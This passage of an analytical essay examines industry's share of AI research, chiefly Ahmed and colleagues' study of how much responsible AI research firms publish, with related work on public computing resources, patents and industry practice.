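The survey suggests that public computing power alone would be a limited remedy. Gelles and colleagues asked respondents which kinds of government help they would find useful, and more chose grants than computing power. They also warn that free computing power might go mostly to people who already use a lot of it, which would widen the gap among researchers.

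Immigration looks more urgent now than when the team wrote the Brookings article. The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the US has fallen by 89% since 2017, according to Stanford HAI. Access has also become harder. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code. A university supercomputer can't make up for that, because outsiders need information from the company to check how it trained a model.

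US officials have taken up some of these concerns. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which cited the 2020 paper, concluded in 2021 that consolidation in the AI industry threatened the country's technological competitiveness. In 2023 a federal task force proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years on a National AI Research Resource, which would give researchers computing power, data and other tools. The Brookings article called even this amount modest compared with industry's spending.

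By late 2026 the resource was moving from a pilot towards a permanent service. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) reports that the pilot supported about 900 research teams and educators across all 50 states in its first two and a half years. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation (NSF) awarded $35 million for an operations center, which UC San Diego and UT Austin will run jointly (Jamison, *NSF Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource*, 2026). The award pays for running the service, not for all the computing power researchers will use.

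In August 2026 NSF announced a separate $100 million program to expand access to computing power through state and regional partnerships. The new operations center is still working out how the permanent national resource will run. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* argues that this is the time to ask whether the resource will reach researchers at institutions with less funding and equipment, and whether those researchers will know how to use it.

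## How much research firms do on the social effects of AI

Firms and universities may prefer different questions, so industry's growing share of AI research could also change what the field studies. Ahmed, Das, Martin and Banerjee examined this for responsible AI research, which they define as the systematic study of AI's ethical, social and legal dimensions. It covers subjects such as biased algorithms, privacy and AI's effects on human rights. They use the term "conventional" for all other AI research, such as work on making models more accurate.

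In the January 2026 revision of their study, Ahmed and colleagues conclude that firms do little responsible AI research compared with universities, and that they concentrate on its technical side. They think this could hurt the firms as well as the public. A firm that does research in a field can usually understand and apply outside discoveries more easily, an ability strategy scholars call absorptive capacity. A firm without fairness researchers, for example, may struggle to use what universities learn about fairness.

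### The firms and universities in the study

The study starts with 1,771 firms that hold at least one US patent in AI. Of these, 519 published at least one AI paper between 2010 and 2022. It compares the firms with the 100 leading universities in computer science research over the same years. Ahmed and colleagues collected both groups' peer-reviewed papers on every subject, 679,919 from the firms and 5,265,419 from the universities.

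They mainly compare the universities with the 100 firms that have the most AI papers. This list looks quite different from today's AI industry. It includes Pfizer, Volkswagen and the oil services company Halliburton as well as Google, Microsoft and IBM, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. All 100 universities are American, while many of the firms are Asian or European, so differences between countries could explain part of any gap.

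### How the classifier works

Nobody could read almost six million papers, so Ahmed and colleagues trained a program to find the ones on responsible AI. They gave it 7,355 examples, of which 930 were responsible AI papers, mostly from the field's three leading conferences, FAccT, AIES and EAAMO. The program classifies a new paper in three steps:

1. SciBERT, a language model trained on scientific articles, reads the abstract and gives it a score *a* between 0 and 1.
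2. XGBoost, a method that combines many simple decision rules, gives a score *t* based on the title and the name of the journal or conference.
3. The program calculates 0.7*a* + 0.3*t* and labels the paper as responsible AI if the result is above 0.5.

The abstract counts for more because it contains more information about the paper. If it scores 0.6 and the title and venue score 0.2, the total is 0.48 and the paper just misses the cutoff.

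Ahmed and colleagues checked 500 classified papers by hand and found that the program was right 92.4% of the time. This is limited evidence that the program works well, because responsible AI papers are rare. If they made up one paper in 40, a program that never found any would be right 97.5% of the time. The F1 score is more useful because it is high only when a program finds most of the papers it should and picks few wrong ones. SciBERT's F1 score was 0.88 out of 1 on examples held back from training.

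Two other methods also showed firms doing proportionally less responsible AI research than universities. One was a search of titles and abstracts for more than 170 terms suggested by eight experts. The search picked up some irrelevant papers, such as one on "proportional fairness" in WiFi networks. In the other, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, a large language model, classified papers after being given a few dozen labeled examples.

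### Most firms publish nothing, but a few publish a lot

Only 34.5% of the 519 firms, about 179, published any responsible AI research. The 100 leading firms generally published fewer responsible AI papers per conventional AI paper than the universities did. The gap was about as large when Ahmed and colleagues weighted papers by their citations, dividing each paper's total by its age in years plus one to reduce the advantage of older papers.

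Industry's share of the papers at responsible AI conferences also did not grow. From 2018 to 2022, between 20% and 23% of papers at the three conferences had an industry author, while the share at ten leading conventional AI conferences rose from 29% to 37%. In a broader collection of 36,022 responsible AI papers from journals and conferences, industry's share was about 15% or less each year. Because the field was growing, firms may well have been publishing more responsible AI papers even though their share was flat.

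As in the 2020 paper on computing power, Ahmed and colleagues also divided the credit for each paper. For a paper with *n* authors, industry's share is:

(1/*n*) × Σ(*â*ᵢ/*a*ᵢ)

Here *a*ᵢ is the number of affiliations author *i* has, and *â*ᵢ is how many of them are with companies. Suppose a paper has four authors, one who works only for a company, one who splits their affiliation between a company and a university, and two who work only for universities. Industry's share of the paper is (1 + 0.5 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.375, whereas the simpler method would count the whole paper as industry's. By this measure, industry's share of conventional AI research doubled over the period, while its share of responsible AI research barely changed.

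IBM, Google and Microsoft are exceptions, publishing responsible AI research at rates comparable to elite universities. Of the 50 most-cited papers from the three conferences, 25 have an industry author, a far higher share than among all the papers there. Ten of the 50 have a Google author and nine have a Microsoft author. Nineteen of the 25 papers with an industry author also have authors from outside industry.

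Ahmed and colleagues give these exceptions more weight in the revision than they did in a 2024 summary, where they described a "concerning trend" and an "urgent need" for firms to do more. In the 2026 abstract, they refer instead to "notable heterogeneity" and write that the patterns "raise important questions". The milder wording suits the evidence better, because an average across firms as different as Google and Halliburton doesn't describe either well.

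The data seem to have changed less than the wording. The 2024 summary said that about 90% of the 1,771 firms did no responsible AI research, which fits the revision's count of 179 firms that did, about 10% of the total. It also said that only 11.2% of the 519 publishing firms were involved, which is about 58 firms. The same number of firms showed what the summary called "meaningful engagement", so the 11.2% probably leaves out firms with only a few papers.

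### Firms concentrate on technical topics

To compare topics, Ahmed and colleagues used papers written entirely within one sector, 391 from firms and 10,408 from universities. They sorted the abstracts into ten topics by the words they contained, then calculated how much of each sector's work fell into each topic.

Firms concentrated on bias, algorithmic fairness, how people interact with AI, and explainable AI, which tries to show why a model reached a decision. Universities also wrote a lot about bias, but they paid more attention to moral questions and to inequality. Both studied privacy. Firms' abstracts mentioned human rights and the environment less often than universities' did. The result was similar with a random sample of 400 academic papers, so the much larger number of university papers doesn't fully explain it.

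Firms and universities worked on similar topics in conventional AI, so the difference seems to be specific to responsible AI. One likely reason is that firms prefer research they can use in products. Regulation may also matter. The revision cites Ahmed's working paper with Polidoro and Das on the GDPR to support the idea that explainable products help firms meet legal requirements. It also cites the working paper on how market incentives affect what different kinds of organisation choose to study.

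The topic results have some problems. Leaving out joint papers makes the comparison cleaner, but it also removes most of industry's best-known work. Ahmed and colleagues write in the main text that industry's topics became more concentrated over time, but their appendix shows the number of topics rising from four in 2018 to seven in 2022 for industry, and from eight to ten for universities. Firms also wrote far fewer of these papers than universities, so they would probably have covered fewer topics even if their interests were just as broad.

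A more serious concern is that some of the academic papers may not be about AI. The most typical words in the topic labeled "Equitable AI" include "poverty", "inequality", "income" and "households", but not "AI" or "algorithm", so the papers in it look like ordinary social science. Universities employ many economists and sociologists, so if the classifier misclassified their papers as responsible AI research, it would have exaggerated both the amount and the variety of universities' work in the field. The figures from the three responsible AI conferences don't have this problem because they don't depend on the classifier.

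### Patents rarely cite responsible AI research

Ahmed and colleagues used patents to look for signs that firms apply this research. Patents cite earlier work, including scientific papers. For example, an IBM patent on detecting unintended bias in chatbots cites a paper on the ethics of dialogue systems. The team searched for the papers it was studying among 32.7 million citations in US patents, and separately among the citations in 141,770 AI patents. The table shows how many different papers the patents cited.

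| Patents and source of papers | Responsible AI | Conventional AI | Not AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All US patents, industry papers | 88 | 7,532 | 26,970 |
| All US patents, university papers | 396 | 15,236 | 140,508 |
| AI patents, industry papers | 3 | 1,438 | 908 |
| AI patents, university papers | 17 | 1,949 | 2,541 |

Patents cited very few responsible AI papers, but there were also far fewer of them to cite than conventional AI papers. Among university papers, patents cited 2.6 on responsible AI for every 100 on conventional AI. Ahmed and colleagues use 2.5 per 100 as a reference line in their charts of research output. If universities' output is close to that line, patents cite their responsible AI papers about as often as one would expect from the number published. To show neglect, the study would need to compare the percentage of papers cited in each field.

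The counts of 3 and 17 also provide almost no evidence of how firms use recent work, because Ahmed's data on AI patents end in 2018, the year FAccT began. Septiandri, Constantinides and Quercia (2024), in *The Impact of Responsible AI Research on Innovation and Development*, followed 1,747 responsible AI papers from 2015 to 2022 and estimated that they take more than eight years on average to appear in a patent. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge the delay but reply that some AI patents do cite recent papers on other subjects.

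Patents may also be a poor measure of how firms use this research. If a study finds that a hiring tool disadvantages women, a firm could change or withdraw the tool without inventing anything. Septiandri and colleagues found that only 3% to 8% of papers, depending on the topic, reached patents, while 42% to 55% had code in public repositories, usually within about a year. Patents therefore capture only a small part of the research's practical output, though the repositories don't prove that firms used the code, since much of it may come from the papers' own authors.

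Ahmed and colleagues accept that firms have other ways to apply responsible AI research. IBM released AI Fairness 360, a free toolkit with more than 70 measures of fairness, and Salesforce set up an ethics office in 2018. The researchers also point out that IBM, Microsoft and Google, which publish a lot of responsible AI research, are the firms whose patents cite it most. They see this as a sign of absorptive capacity, but these firms also hold many patents and might top the list anyway.

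### Safety research outside journals and conferences

The study counts only peer-reviewed papers, and AI companies post much of their safety research on their own websites. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge this gap, but reply that peer review matters for public trust and that working with academics helps firms use outside research. Those are good reasons to want firms to publish in journals and at conferences, but peer-reviewed papers are still an incomplete measure of the research firms do.

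*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared research on generative AI from five leading AI companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. It included reports from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites. When credit for each paper was divided among its authors, 16% of the companies' papers dealt with safety and reliability, compared with 12% of the universities'.

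This is the opposite of Ahmed's result, but the two studies measure different things. Strauss and colleagues looked at five of the companies most involved in AI research, while Ahmed's team studied hundreds of firms, including many for which AI is a sideline. The Strauss team's definition of safety and reliability also includes a lot of work on alignment, which means getting a model to behave as its developers intend. A lab could do a lot of alignment research and still publish little about discrimination or human rights.

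The two studies largely agree on topics. Strauss and colleagues found that companies concentrated on aligning and testing models before release, while universities did most of the work on ethics and bias. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with risks from AI in use, such as misinformation, persuasion or errors in medicine, compared with 6% of the universities'. The companies had the equivalent of 8 papers on misinformation, and the universities 53. These figures come from a short list of search terms, so they probably miss some relevant work. Even so, Ahmed's claim that industry's research is narrow is better supported than his claim that there is little of it, at least for the leading AI companies.

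### What firms do without publishing

Ahmed's main data end in 2022, though a supplementary check of FAccT in 2023 showed a similar trend in industry participation. More recent evidence comes from *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, a review by Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) of 161 studies of industry practitioners published between 2019 and August 2025. In the early studies, many developers had never tested their systems for fairness, and some discovered bias by accident or through casual conversations. From 2023 onwards, more developers described established tests and dedicated jobs. Some managers had begun to judge employees' performance partly on the quality of their documentation.

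Deng and colleagues also found persistent problems, especially a lack of training and uneven support from employers. Their evidence comes mostly from interviews, and people who agree to discuss responsible AI may care about it more than their colleagues do. Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft Research, so they know the subject well but are also connected to one of the main companies involved. Still, the review is good evidence that a firm can do more responsible AI work without publishing more papers.

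The review also suggests that Ahmed's interest in regulation is worthwhile. In four surveys that asked practitioners to rank their concerns, privacy came first each time, and European practitioners often said they knew about it because of the GDPR. Practitioners agreed much less on how important fairness and transparency were.

Ahmed and colleagues suggest that governments fund research independent of commercial interests and encourage firms to disclose their own responsible AI research. Strauss and colleagues propose giving outsiders access to data on how AI systems behave in use. Academics would get limited samples with privacy protections, accredited auditors would see more, and regulators could demand further records. Independent researchers could then study harms that a company has little incentive to investigate in public.
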